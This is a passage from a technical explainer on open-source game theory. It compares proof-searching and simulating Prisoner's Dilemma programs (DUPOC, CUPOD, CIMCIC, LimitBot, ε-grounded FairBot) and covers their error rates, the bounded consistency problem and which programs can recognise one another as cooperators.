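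In Oesterheld's further examples, DUPOC without a limit cooperates with a program of his own that runs its opponent and occasionally cooperates at random. It also cooperates with CIMCIC, a program of Critch and colleagues that searches for a proof of a conditional statement, and with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent both cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. DUPOC and CliqueBot defect against each other.

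Such results do not always carry over to programs that limit the length of the proofs they search. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot with a limit of k symbols but could not determine whether it cooperates with DUPOC(k), because the answer depends on an open question about how long certain proofs must be.

The results that Duclaux and colleagues obtained for large k show how the two programs treat the same opponents.

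| Opponent | Outcome for DUPOC(k) | Outcome for CUPOD(k) |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | (C,C) | (C,C) |
| **DefectBot** | (D,D) | (D,D) |
| **TitForTatBot** | (C,C) | (C,C) |
| **DBot** | (D,C), on an unproved assumption | (C,C) |
| **DUPOC(k)** | (C,C) | (C,D) |
| **CUPOD(k)** | (D,C) | (D,D) |

CUPOD(k) makes one error against these opponents and DUPOC(k) makes two, but CUPOD(k) earns only 5 points while DUPOC(k) earns 12. This is partly because CUPOD(k) loses a point from its error, while DUPOC(k) earns 3 from each of its errors.

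TitForTatBot and DBot both cooperate with DUPOC(k), but only TitForTatBot does so legibly. TitForTatBot copies what DUPOC(k) does to CooperateBot, so it cooperates because DUPOC(k) finds a proof that CooperateBot cooperates. A short proof of TitForTatBot's cooperation can include that proof. DBot does the opposite of what DUPOC(k) does to DefectBot, so it cooperates because DUPOC(k) finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To verify DBot's cooperation, DUPOC(k) would need a proof of at most k symbols that its own search through proofs of up to k symbols fails.

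## Does a larger budget remove the errors?

DUPOC(k) could prove that DBot cooperates if its proofs were allowed to be long enough to reason about a complete search through proofs of up to k symbols. Raising k does not help, because that search is DUPOC(k)'s own and grows with k. Tests that run their opponents for a limited number of steps have a similar problem.

### More time than the opponent

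LimitBot(t) runs its opponent for at most t steps, copies the opponent's action if the opponent returns one, and otherwise defects. The earlier example used LimitBot(1,000). If simulating one step of another program takes ten steps, LimitBot(1,000,000) needs up to about 10 million steps. Its errors depend on how long the rules let its opponents run.

| Time limit for opponents | Cooperators that LimitBot(1,000,000) wrongly rejects |
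|---|---|
| **1 million steps** | none |
| **5 million steps** | those that take more than 1 million steps to answer |
| **11 million steps** | the same kind, which now includes its own contrarian |

If opponents can run for at most 1 million steps, they all answer before LimitBot(1,000,000) stops simulating them, so the test is exact. If they can run for 5 million, a program that counts to 1 million and then returns C is too slow to finish within the simulation. If they can run for 11 million, an opponent has time to run LimitBot(1,000,000). The contrarian does this once and reverses the result, so it needs only slightly more than the 10 million steps LimitBot takes.

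The designer can raise t to 11 million, which makes the test exact on all these opponents. LimitBot then needs up to about 110 million steps, and any opponent with slightly more time than that can contradict it.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that no shortcut lets a test predict every slow opponent without running it to the end. Let f(n) be the time limit for an input of length n, and suppose a program can compute f(n) within that limit. Then there is a yes-or-no question that some program answers in about f(n) × log f(n) steps, but that no program answers in a number of steps that grows more slowly than f(n).

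The proof is another diagonal argument, roughly about whether a given program accepts its own text within the time limit. If some program could always answer this much faster, a programmer could use it to write a program that does the opposite of what the answer predicts. The factor log f(n) accounts for the extra time needed to run another program while counting its steps, and on some kinds of machine a constant factor is enough.

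Suppose a test may take about n² steps, where n is the length of the opponent's text, and opponents may take about n³. For a text of 10,000 characters, that is 100 million steps against 1 trillion. By the time hierarchy theorem, some program M can answer in about n³ steps a yes-or-no question that no program can answer in about n². For each input x, there is an opponent that runs M on x, then cooperates if the answer is yes and defects if it is no. A test that judged all these opponents correctly would answer M's question in about n² steps, which is impossible.

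These opponents ignore the tester, as the program Q does in the reduction from the halting problem, but unlike Q they always halt, so a rule that admits only halting programs doesn't exclude them. The theorem is about growth rates, so it doesn't give the length at which a particular test first fails.

A player can therefore get an exact test by having much more time than the opponent, but two players cannot both have this advantage. Suppose the rules give both a limit of L steps. A program that stops well before L has a contrarian that fits within the limit. If simulating one step takes ten, a program that spends all its time running the opponent simulates only about L/10 of the opponent's steps, so it must use its default action against opponents that take longer.

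Two copies of LimitBot(t) defect against each other however large t is. If one copy answered within t steps, the other would simulate all of those steps and take longer, which is impossible because identical copies take equally long. Both simulations therefore reach the limit, and both programs defect. Two copies of LenientBot also reach their limit, but they cooperate by default.

Giving only one player more time makes that player's verdict correct but does not produce cooperation. When LimitBot(1,000) plays LimitBot(1,000,000), the program with the smaller limit gets no answer and defects. The program with the larger limit simulates this, correctly predicts defection and defects too.

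### A higher limit on proof length

For DUPOC(k), the budget k is the maximum number of symbols in a proof. Critch counts symbols instead of lines because a three-line proof could have a line too long for any computer to store. Raising k lets DUPOC(k) recognise more cooperators, and it stays unexploitable at every k.

The proof that DUPOC(k) needs against CooperateBot gets only slightly longer as k rises. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a single proof of fixed length shows that CooperateBot cooperates with DUPOC(k) for every k. Applying it to a particular k also requires writing down k, which takes about log k symbols. If k is 1 billion, for example, it has 30 binary digits. The complete proof therefore fits within the limit of k symbols for every large enough k.

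The same reasoning applies to every fixed program that halts and always cooperates. A proof that it cooperates exists, so DUPOC(k) accepts it once k is large enough. These programs include the contrarian built against a DUPOC program with a lower limit. But every DUPOC(k) has its own contrarian, so it rejects some cooperators however large k is.

A higher limit can also change what the opponent does, because the opponent reads the limit in DUPOC's source code. One of the troll programs defects against DUPOC(k) for one particular k and cooperates with every other program. If a designer happens to raise the limit to that k, the troll program defects. DUPOC still judges it correctly, but both players now get 0.

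Raising the limit helps less against opponents whose own limit rises with it. For example, DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k) at every k, although CUPOD(k) cooperates. Critch and colleagues noted that in this match, one program's search might run out without the other program being able to prove it.

### Proving that a search fails

Some programs cooperate only because they searched for a proof and did not find one. To accept such a program, DUPOC(k) must find a proof of at most k symbols that the program's search fails. If that search also covers proofs of up to k symbols, DUPOC(k)'s proof must rule out every text of up to k symbols without exceeding k symbols itself.

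When a program's search through proofs of up to k symbols fails, there is not always a proof of at most k symbols that the program takes its default action, even though the failure is a simple fact about a finite number of texts. Duclaux and colleagues show this with AntiBot, which defects against its own copy because its search for a proof of that defection fails. If a failed search always guaranteed a proof of that length for the default action, there would be a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against its copy, and AntiBot's search would have found it.

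The assumption is therefore false, so at least one failed search has no proof of its failure within its own limit. The argument works for every k, so raising the limit does not eliminate such searches. But the argument does not show how much longer the missing proof must be, or whether other failed searches have the same problem.

### DUPOC against CupodTrollBot

CupodTrollBot(k) is the troll program that defects only against CUPOD(k). It recognises CUPOD(k) by searching for a proof that the opponent's text is CUPOD(k)'s text:

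```
CupodTrollBot(k)(opponent):
    for each text of at most k symbols:
        if the text proves that the opponent is CUPOD(k):
            return D
    return C
```

When CupodTrollBot(k) meets DUPOC(k), it searches for a proof that DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k). That statement is false, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates for every k. DUPOC(k) searches for a proof that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates, which is true only because CupodTrollBot(k)'s search fails. DUPOC(k)'s move therefore depends on whether a proof of that failure fits into k symbols.

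| | Such a proof fits into k symbols | No such proof fits |
|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC(k)** | finds it and cooperates | finds nothing and defects |
| **CupodTrollBot(k)** | cooperates | cooperates |
| **Outcome** | (C,C) | (D,C) |
| **Payoffs** | 2 and 2 | 3 and −1 |

The difficulty comes from how CupodTrollBot is written. A program that compared the opponent's text with CUPOD(k)'s character by character would treat every opponent as CupodTrollBot does once k is large. Its cooperation with DUPOC(k) would have a short proof, because the texts of DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) are short and differ at a definite place. DUPOC(k) would therefore cooperate with it for large k. CupodTrollBot also cooperates with DUPOC(k) for large k, but there may be no short proof that it does.

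### The bounded consistency problem

Proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails is nearly the same task as proving that the proof system has no short contradictions. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Each statement leads to the other:

- **From consistency to cooperation.** There is a short proof that DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) have different texts. A proof of at most k symbols that their texts are the same would therefore give a contradiction only slightly longer than k symbols. So a proof that there is no such contradiction becomes, with a few more lines, a proof that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates.
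- **From cooperation to consistency.** Every statement follows from a contradiction. If there were one of slightly fewer than k symbols, a few more lines would turn it into a proof that DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k), and CupodTrollBot(k) would defect. So a proof that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates leads to a proof that there is no such contradiction.

Duclaux and colleagues proved a precise form of the step from cooperation to consistency. If DUPOC(k) finds its proof, then the proof system can prove Con(n) in at most k plus a multiple of (log k)² symbols, where n is less than k by only a multiple of log k. The extra symbols come from the lines added to DUPOC(k)'s proof, which have to write out the number k.

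The resulting question, called the bounded consistency problem, is whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in a single theorem that Con(n) holds for every n. It can prove Con(n) for each particular n by checking every text of at most n symbols. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* notes that the number of texts grows exponentially with n. This proof is therefore far too long for DUPOC(k).

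Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews what is known about the length of the shortest proof. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0, and asked whether its length is at most polynomial in n. Pudlák later proved that it is. He also raised the lower bound to a multiple of n/(log n)² for proof systems with a rule that lets a proof name an object and keep referring to it. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, dates the higher bound to a 1987 paper by Pudlák.

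| | Number of symbols |
|---|---|
| **Friedman's lower bound** | at least n^ε, for some ε > 0 |
| **Pudlák's lower bound, for some proof systems** | at least a multiple of n/(log n)² |
| **What DUPOC(k) needs, with n close to k** | at most about n |
| **Pudlák's upper bound** | at most a polynomial in n |
| **Checking every text** | exponential in n |

The known bounds on proof length do not settle the match, because the length DUPOC(k) needs lies between them. For n = 1 billion, the lower bound of n/(log n)² is about 1.1 million, leaving aside the constant factor. A proof within these bounds could be hundreds of times shorter than DUPOC(k) needs, or much too long.

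Friedman's bound also implies Gödel's theorem, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. If the system could prove that Con(n) holds for every n, it could substitute any particular n and get a proof of Con(n) with about log n symbols, which is fewer than the bound allows for large n. The proof of the bound uses a sentence that means "I have no proof of at most n symbols". The statement that AntiBot defects against its copy has the same form, because AntiBot defects exactly when that statement has no proof of at most k symbols.

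The answer may also depend on how one counts symbols. Pudlák notes that proofs in one of the usual proof systems can be translated into another with at most a polynomial increase in length. A proof of polynomial length stays polynomial after translation, but one just under k symbols could easily grow to well over k. Two proof systems that prove the same theorems could therefore give different outcomes for DUPOC(k) against CupodTrollBot(k).

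### Unequal limits and stronger proof systems

Raising only DUPOC's limit can settle the match. By the upper bound, Con(n) has a proof of polynomial length, so for large enough k, a DUPOC program whose limit is a suitable power of k can prove that the search of CupodTrollBot(k) fails, and it then cooperates. As with running time, the advantage comes from having a larger budget than the opponent, which two players cannot both have.

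A stronger proof system has a similar effect. If DUPOC searched in a system with an added axiom stating that the original system is consistent, it could prove Con(n) for the original system in about log n symbols by substituting n. Barasz and colleagues use a stronger system of this kind for PrudentBot, whose proofs have no length limit. Duclaux and colleagues let all their programs search in the same system, so a larger budget is the only remedy.

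The player with the weaker system may be much worse off. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports a conjecture by Pudlák that a system T has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of the stronger system formed by adding the axiom that T is consistent. If he is right, no fixed power of k would be a high enough limit for a DUPOC program that searches in T and has to prove that searches in the stronger system fail. More generally, according to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), such conjectures imply that any proof in the weaker system rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof. Pudlák warns that they will be extremely difficult to prove, because they would imply that P ≠ NP, an open conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly.

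### The nine undecided pairings

The main matrix of Duclaux and colleagues pairs twelve programs with each other and with their own copies, which gives 78 pairings. They decided 69 of these for all large k. The other nine, which all involve DUPOC(k) or CIMCIC(k), depend on the bounded consistency problem. CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's.

| Program | Opponents with an undecided outcome |
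|---|---|
| **DUPOC(k)** | DBot, EBot, CupodTrollBot(k), DIMDID(k) |
| **CIMCIC(k)** | DBot, EBot, CUPOD(k), CupodTrollBot(k), and the troll that targets DUPOC(k) |

EBot, like DBot, defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot, but it also checks how the program treats other opponents. DIMDID(k) is CIMCIC(k) with C and D exchanged, so it defects if it finds a proof that its own defection implies that the opponent defects.

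In seven of the nine pairings, the opponent certainly cooperates, so the outcome depends only on whether DUPOC(k) or CIMCIC(k) can prove this within its budget. The outcome is (C,C) if it can and (D,C) if it cannot. The match between CUPOD(k) and CIMCIC(k) has three possible outcomes, because each program's search may or may not succeed. With CUPOD's action first, these are (C,C), (D,D) and (C,D). Critch and colleagues listed this match as an open problem with the same three possibilities. Exchanging C and D turns this match into the one between DUPOC(k) and DIMDID(k), which therefore also has three possible outcomes.

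Duclaux and colleagues report all nine matches as if the required proofs did not fit into k symbols. Under this convention, DUPOC(k) or CIMCIC(k) defects against a cooperator in every match. They present this as a convention, not a result, and none of their theorems assumes it. Their Lean code instead states what happens in each case. The AntiBot argument makes the convention plausible, since it shows that some failed searches have no short enough proof of failure, but it does not cover these nine matches. Showing that every proof of Con(n) needs noticeably more than n symbols would confirm the convention for all nine.

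In the smaller library of eight programs, only two results rest on an unproved assumption about proof length: DUPOC(k) against DBot and against EBot, both among the undecided pairings. If the proofs did fit within the budget, both matches would end in (C,C), and DUPOC(k) would no longer wrongly reject either program. Its total against the eight programs, including its own copy, would fall from 15 points to 13, because it earns 3 points from each false rejection and 2 from mutual cooperation.

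Duclaux and colleagues repeated their population simulations under the opposite assumption to see how much the convention matters. Full cooperation remained an equilibrium, and 959 of 1,000 random starting populations reached it, compared with all 1,000 under the convention. The other 41 were still at full defection when the simulation ended. DUPOC(k) can spread in such populations, but only very slowly.

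## Can random simulation of the opponent avoid the choice?

A program that runs its opponent without any limit needs no default action, because it copies whatever the opponent does. Two such programs never finish when they play each other, because they simulate each other in an endless chain. A time limit ends the chain, but two copies of LimitBot then defect against each other.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the chain with a random choice. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copies the opponent:

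```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    return opponent(ε-grounded FairBot)
```

Every copy of this program in the chain has a chance of answering at once. When two copies play each other, the chain eventually ends with a program that returns C. The program that ran it copies that C, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate. The two programs don't need identical text or the same ε. One of them can have ε = 0, since the other still ends the chain.

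Duclaux and colleagues consider simulation and proof closely related, because a finished simulation proves what the simulated program does. The connection is weaker for a program that chooses at random, because a simulation shows only one possible action and the program may act differently in the match.

### The number of nested simulations

Let E be the average number of nested simulations that one ε-grounded FairBot sets off against its copy. With probability ε, it starts none. Otherwise it starts one, and the simulated copy is then in the same position as the original, so it sets off E more on average. Therefore

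E = (1 − ε)(1 + E), which gives E = (1 − ε)/ε.

This is 9 simulations for ε = 0.1 and 99 for ε = 0.01. Each player's program runs its own chain, so a match takes twice as many. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with Oesterheld, the host Daniel Filan calls this chain of simulations a little wasteful. Oesterheld agrees and suggests that a compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the chain's length at random and skip the simulations.

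The number of nested simulations matters when the opponent has a time limit. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which copies its opponent's action if the simulation finishes within a second and otherwise defects. Suppose that a second is long enough for 50 nested runs of ε-grounded FairBot. If ε = 0.1, the chance that none of the 50 runs cooperates without simulating its opponent is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so BudgetBot almost always cooperates. If ε = 0.01, the chance is about 61%, so BudgetBot usually defects.

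### Errors against simple opponents

If an opponent always cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot, the test never rejects it, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too. If an opponent always defects, the test still wrongly accepts it with probability ε, and ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with a defector. Against DefectBot, this error loses it ε points on average.

The designer still has to choose a default action, which the program returns without looking at the opponent. With D as the default, the program would never cooperate with DefectBot, but it would defect against CooperateBot with probability ε. Two copies would also always defect, because the last program in the chain of simulations would return D and each program before it would copy that action.

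The low error rates do not contradict the theorem that every total program misjudges its contrarian, because that theorem covers programs that always return the same action when they read the same text. ε-grounded FairBot can return different actions for the same text. It also isn't total, since with probability 1 − ε it runs forever against an opponent that runs forever.

Opponents that choose at random cause more errors. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. It copies the simulated opponent, while the real opponent makes a separate random choice. For ε = 0.1, the results are these, with the action of ε-grounded FairBot first:

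| Opponent | Opponent cooperates | (C,D) | (D,C) | Payoff of ε-grounded FairBot | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| **DBot** | 90% | 9.1% | 8.1% | 1.79 | 1.83 |
| **A fair coin** | 50% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| **DefectBot** | 0% | 10% | 0% | −0.1 | 0.3 |

DBot runs ε-grounded FairBot against DefectBot and returns the opposite action, so it cooperates nine times in ten. No test can correctly predict the fair-coin program's action more than half the time, because the program's code doesn't determine how the coin will land.

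### Why cooperating pays best

In the payoffs used here, the opponent's cooperation is worth 3 points to a player, and the player's own cooperation costs 1 point. A player who cooperates with probability q against a program that cooperates with probability x therefore earns 3x − q on average. Against ε-grounded FairBot, x = ε + (1 − ε)q, so the opponent earns

3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

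If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with q, from 3ε points for DefectBot to 2 for a program that always cooperates. At ε = 2/3 every opponent earns 2, and above that DefectBot earns the most. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium when ε is at most 2/3, as Oesterheld proved.

The calculation assumes that the simulated opponent cooperates as often as the real one. This assumption holds because both read the same source code and nothing in that code shows which of them is in the real match.

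Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The random C corresponds to the first round, and each level of simulation adds another round. Suppose a repeated game ends after each round with probability ε, so that it lasts 1/ε rounds on average. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat loses 1 point, only in the first round, which averages ε points per round. ε-grounded FairBot loses the same amount to DefectBot.

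Simulation doesn't always give a randomising opponent a reason to cooperate fully. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot, which either splits a $40,000 profit with her or steals the loan. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot first. If the simulation reveals what the robot will actually do, there is an equilibrium in which both players do better than without simulation.

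If the simulation reveals only the robot's probabilities, the benefit disappears. Lending is profitable for Alice on average if the robot cooperates more than five times in six, so Bob has a reason to submit one that cooperates barely more often than that. Alice then cannot recover the cost of simulating, and the only equilibrium is that she does not lend. Because Alice either lends or does not, Bob can defect up to a threshold without losing her trust. ε-grounded FairBot has no such threshold, and becomes less likely to cooperate the more often its opponent defects.

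### The contrarian of ε-grounded FairBot

The contrarian N runs ε-grounded FairBot on N's own source code and returns the opposite action. The run inside N and the run in the match use separate random numbers, so they may return different actions, and N can no longer guarantee that its action differs from FairBot's.

Let x be the probability that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with N. N then cooperates with probability 1 − x. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulated N, so

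x = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − x), which gives x = 1/(2 − ε).

For ε = 0.1, x is 10/19, or about 52.6%. The four outcomes then have these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability | For ε = 0.1 | Payoff of ε-grounded FairBot | N's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(C,C)** | x(1 − x) | 24.9% | 2 | 2 |
| **(C,D)** | x² | 27.7% | −1 | 3 |
| **(D,C)** | (1 − x)² | 22.4% | 3 | −1 |
| **(D,D)** | x(1 − x) | 24.9% | 0 | 0 |

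The test makes a false acceptance or a false rejection in 50.1% of matches. On average, ε-grounded FairBot earns 0.89 points and N earns 1.11. A selfish player would not submit N, because CooperateBot would earn 2 points against ε-grounded FairBot.

### A bound for every randomised test

The same reasoning applies to any tester that chooses at random, as long as it halts with probability 1 when it meets its contrarian. Let x be the probability that the tester cooperates. The contrarian samples the tester once and returns the opposite, so it defects with probability x. An error occurs if the tester cooperates and the contrarian defects, which has probability x², or if the tester defects and the contrarian cooperates, which has probability (1 − x)². The total is

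x² + (1 − x)² = ½ + 2(x − ½)².

The last term is never negative, so the tester is wrong at least half the time. A tester that never varies its action has x = 0 or x = 1 and is wrong every time. Random choice can therefore cut the error rate against the contrarian from 100% to 50%, but no further.

Tossing a fair coin achieves the minimum error rate, but it is wrong half the time about CooperateBot and DefectBot. ε-grounded FairBot comes within 0.2 percentage points of that minimum against its contrarian, and it judges CooperateBot and DefectBot much more accurately.

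A contrarian can raise the error rate by sampling the tester many times and returning the opposite of the more common result. Against a tester that cooperates 90% of the time, the error rate is 82% with one sample and nearly 90% with very many. This doesn't work against ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1, because FairBot simulates the contrarian in return. A contrarian that ran FairBot three times would set off 2.7 further runs of itself on average, each of which would do the same, so the match might never end.

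The bound also depends on the two programs using separate random numbers. If the tester takes its random numbers from a list that the opponent can also read, the contrarian can run the tester on that list, learn what it will do, and do the opposite, which brings the error rate back to 100%.

If ε-grounded FairBot uses such a list and passes the rest of it to each program it simulates, it still has a 10/19 probability of cooperating with its contrarian when ε = 0.1. The outcome is (C,D) in those matches and (D,C) in the others. The average payoffs remain 0.89 and 1.11 because they depend only on how often each program cooperates.

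### Simulating several opponents

The shared list also lets programs simulate several opponents. With separate random numbers, a program that runs two opponents starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average, and each of these does the same. If h is the probability that this process ends, then h = ε + (1 − ε)h², since both simulations must end. For ε below 1/2, the smaller solution applies, h = ε/(1 − ε). This is 1/9 for ε = 0.1, so each program would run forever eight times in nine. A match among three such programs finishes only if all three do, which happens about once in 729 matches.

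Running one opponent chosen at random avoids this. Cooper and colleagues show that programs that do so can sustain cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma if ε is at most 1/3. The method fails in games where the players must punish whoever defected first, because one simulation cannot show whether the simulated opponent was punishing someone else.

Cooper and colleagues instead let every program read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program finds the first number below ε and counts how many numbers come before it, which gives T. If T is 0, the program acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on copies of the list with between 1 and T numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs reach the same small number sooner, so their T is smaller, and all the simulations end.

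These programs can respond to a whole simulated history, for example by defecting forever once anyone has defected, whereas ε-grounded FairBot responds only to the opponent's last simulated move. They halt with probability 1, but the number of simulations grows so quickly that their average running time can be infinite. Storing and reusing each result removes this problem, because most of the simulations are duplicates.

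An opponent could still make its action unpredictable by using private random numbers. The programs of Cooper and colleagues can punish this, but Rice's theorem prevents them from deciding whether private numbers affect an opponent's action, so they check only whether the opponent reads any. This check cannot distinguish a program that reads a private number and ignores it from one that uses it.

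### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

With a shared list, simulation can sustain nearly everything Tennenholtz achieved by comparing texts. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can reach any payoffs the players could reach together, even by coordinating on a random signal, provided each player gets strictly more than the amount the others cannot prevent them from getting.

The outcomes need not be fair. In the interview, Oesterheld gives an example where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets 0.8 points and the second gets 2.4. The first player accepts this because the alternative is mutual defection, which gives each player 0.

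Without a shared list, each program must simulate its opponents using its own random numbers. Simulation then sustains fewer outcomes in some games, though not in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar result for all games in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's action. This Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game, since a player gains 3 points if the opponent cooperates and loses 1 point for cooperating.

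The counterexample is a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10, but a pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, so two lawyers are enough to punish a defector. With a shared list, the pirates can therefore sustain full cooperation.

Suppose that the random numbers are private, that the first pirate defects with probability 3/4, and that her program makes the same choice throughout any one tree of simulations. The others then learn nothing more by simulating her several times. Each of them detects a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what she does in the real match. If they hire lawyers whenever they detect a defection, she earns 10.75 on average, because often only one of them hires lawyers. If they defect instead, she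 earns about 10.66. Both are more than the 10 she earns under full cooperation, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

The result also holds outside this family, for every program that uses its opponents only by running them, as long as no program can make the match run forever in response to what it sees. It is an open question exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain without shared randomness.

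Sampling an opponent more than once can help. In a trust game from the same paper, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second player. If sent, the money becomes $6, and the second player either returns $4 (fair) or keeps everything (greedy). Suppose the first player simulates the second player's program once and sends the money if the program is fair in that run. If the program is greedy with probability g, its average payoff is (1 − g)(2 + 4g). This reaches $2.25 at g = 1/4, so being greedy occasionally earns it more than the $2 it gets by always being fair.

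If the first player requires fairness in two independent simulations, the second player's payoff becomes (1 − g)²(2 + 4g). This is at most $2, which it reaches at g = 0, so always being fair is a best response. The extra simulation cannot start an endless chain of simulations because the second player's program does not simulate the first player's.

### Which cooperators recognise one another

ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with programs that search for proofs. Oesterheld proved that any two of DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium, if ε is at most 2/3 and PrudentBot tolerates a little randomness. The proof for DUPOC has three steps:

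1. If there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC, then DUPOC finds it and cooperates.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, then so does ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if it is provable that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, its cooperation is therefore provable, so both programs cooperate.

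CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here. It looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, and step 2 supplies one directly.

Peano arithmetic has no built-in notion of chance, so Oesterheld treats a random program as a deterministic one that receives an endless string of random bits. For ε = 1/8, the program cooperates outright if the first three bits are all 0. Steps 1 and 2 then hold for every string.

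PrudentBot also requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore relaxes this requirement, so that PrudentBot needs to prove only that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.95, PrudentBot defects, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only in the 10% of matches in which it does not simulate its opponent. The designers of the two programs therefore need to choose compatible values of θ and ε, but they don't need to write identical programs.

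CliqueBot defects against ε-grounded FairBot because the texts differ, and ε-grounded FairBot defects in return with probability 1 − ε.

Oesterheld mostly leaves aside the limit on proof length. The bounded version of Löb's theorem supports the same argument for DUPOC(k) when k is large, provided the proof system can handle the random bits. ε-grounded FairBot would then have to run DUPOC(k)'s whole proof search in most matches, which can take time exponential in k.

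Suppose CUPOD(k) plays against ε-grounded FairBot and looks for a proof that its opponent defects whatever the random bits are. No such proof exists in a sound system, because some strings of bits make ε-grounded FairBot cooperate. CUPOD(k) therefore cooperates by default, ε-grounded FairBot copies it, and the outcome is (C,C) for every k. This result does not depend on Löb's theorem. The same rule makes CUPOD(k) cooperate with a program that defects 99% of the time.

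## Does it help to test for something other than cooperation?

The proof-searching and simulating programs described so far mostly try to establish that the opponent cooperates with them. A program can instead search for a proof of some other statement about the opponent. The table lists four examples.

| Program | Statement it tries to prove | If it finds a proof | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
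| **CIMCIC** | if CIMCIC cooperates, the opponent cooperates | C | D |
| **DIMCID** | if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects | D | C |
| **PrudentBot** | the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot | C | D |
| **TrollBot** | the opponent cooperates with DefectBot | C | D |

### Cooperation that implies cooperation

DUPOC(k) has to prove that its opponent will cooperate. CIMCIC(k), short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", has to prove only that the opponent will cooperate if CIMCIC(k) does.

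The words "if" and "implies" have their logical meaning here, so an implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. One action need not cause the other, so an opponent that always cooperates satisfies the implication. CIMCIC(k) therefore cooperates with CooperateBot when k is large.

Critch and colleagues proved that CIMCIC(k) is unexploitable. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. If the proof system is sound, that implication is true, so whenever CIMCIC(k) cooperates, the opponent does too.

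Two exact copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that its cooperation implies the other's. Because the programs are identical, this implication has the form "if A, then A", which has a short proof.

If the programs differ, the argument needs the bounded form of Löb's theorem. The match between CIMCIC(k) and DUPOC(k) shows how it works:

1. Suppose there is a proof of at most k/2 symbols that both programs cooperate.
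2. A few more lines turn it into a proof that CIMCIC(k) cooperates, which is what DUPOC(k) looks for. A few different lines turn it into a proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates if CIMCIC(k) does, which is what CIMCIC(k) looks for. For large k, both proofs fit into k symbols.
3. Both searches succeed, so both programs cooperate.

A short proof of mutual cooperation would therefore make both programs cooperate. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists for large k, so the outcome is (C,C).

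The implication "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" is sometimes much easier to prove than the opponent's cooperation. For example, DUPOC(k) needs Löb's theorem to cooperate with a program that runs its opponent and returns the same action, but CIMCIC(k) can prove the implication directly from that program's code.

The implication is also true whenever CIMCIC(k) defects, because its first half is then false. Every failed search is therefore a failure to prove a true statement. Against DefectBot, for example, the implication is equivalent to "CIMCIC(k) defects". If it had a proof of at most k symbols, CIMCIC(k) would cooperate and the implication would be false, so a sound system has no such proof for any k. CIMCIC(k) therefore correctly defects, which makes the implication true.

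Duclaux and colleagues found that CIMCIC(k) acts exactly as DUPOC(k) does against all eight programs in their library, under their convention for the undecided matches. The choice of test mattered once they added the two troll programs, which had kept a few of the simulated populations from cooperating fully. When they also added CIMCIC(k) and DIMDID(k), every population cooperated fully, and CIMCIC(k) survived in all of them. The troll aimed at DUPOC(k) looks for DUPOC's exact text, so it cooperates with CIMCIC(k). None of the twelve programs targets CIMCIC(k) in this way, so the simulations don't show that its test is harder to attack.

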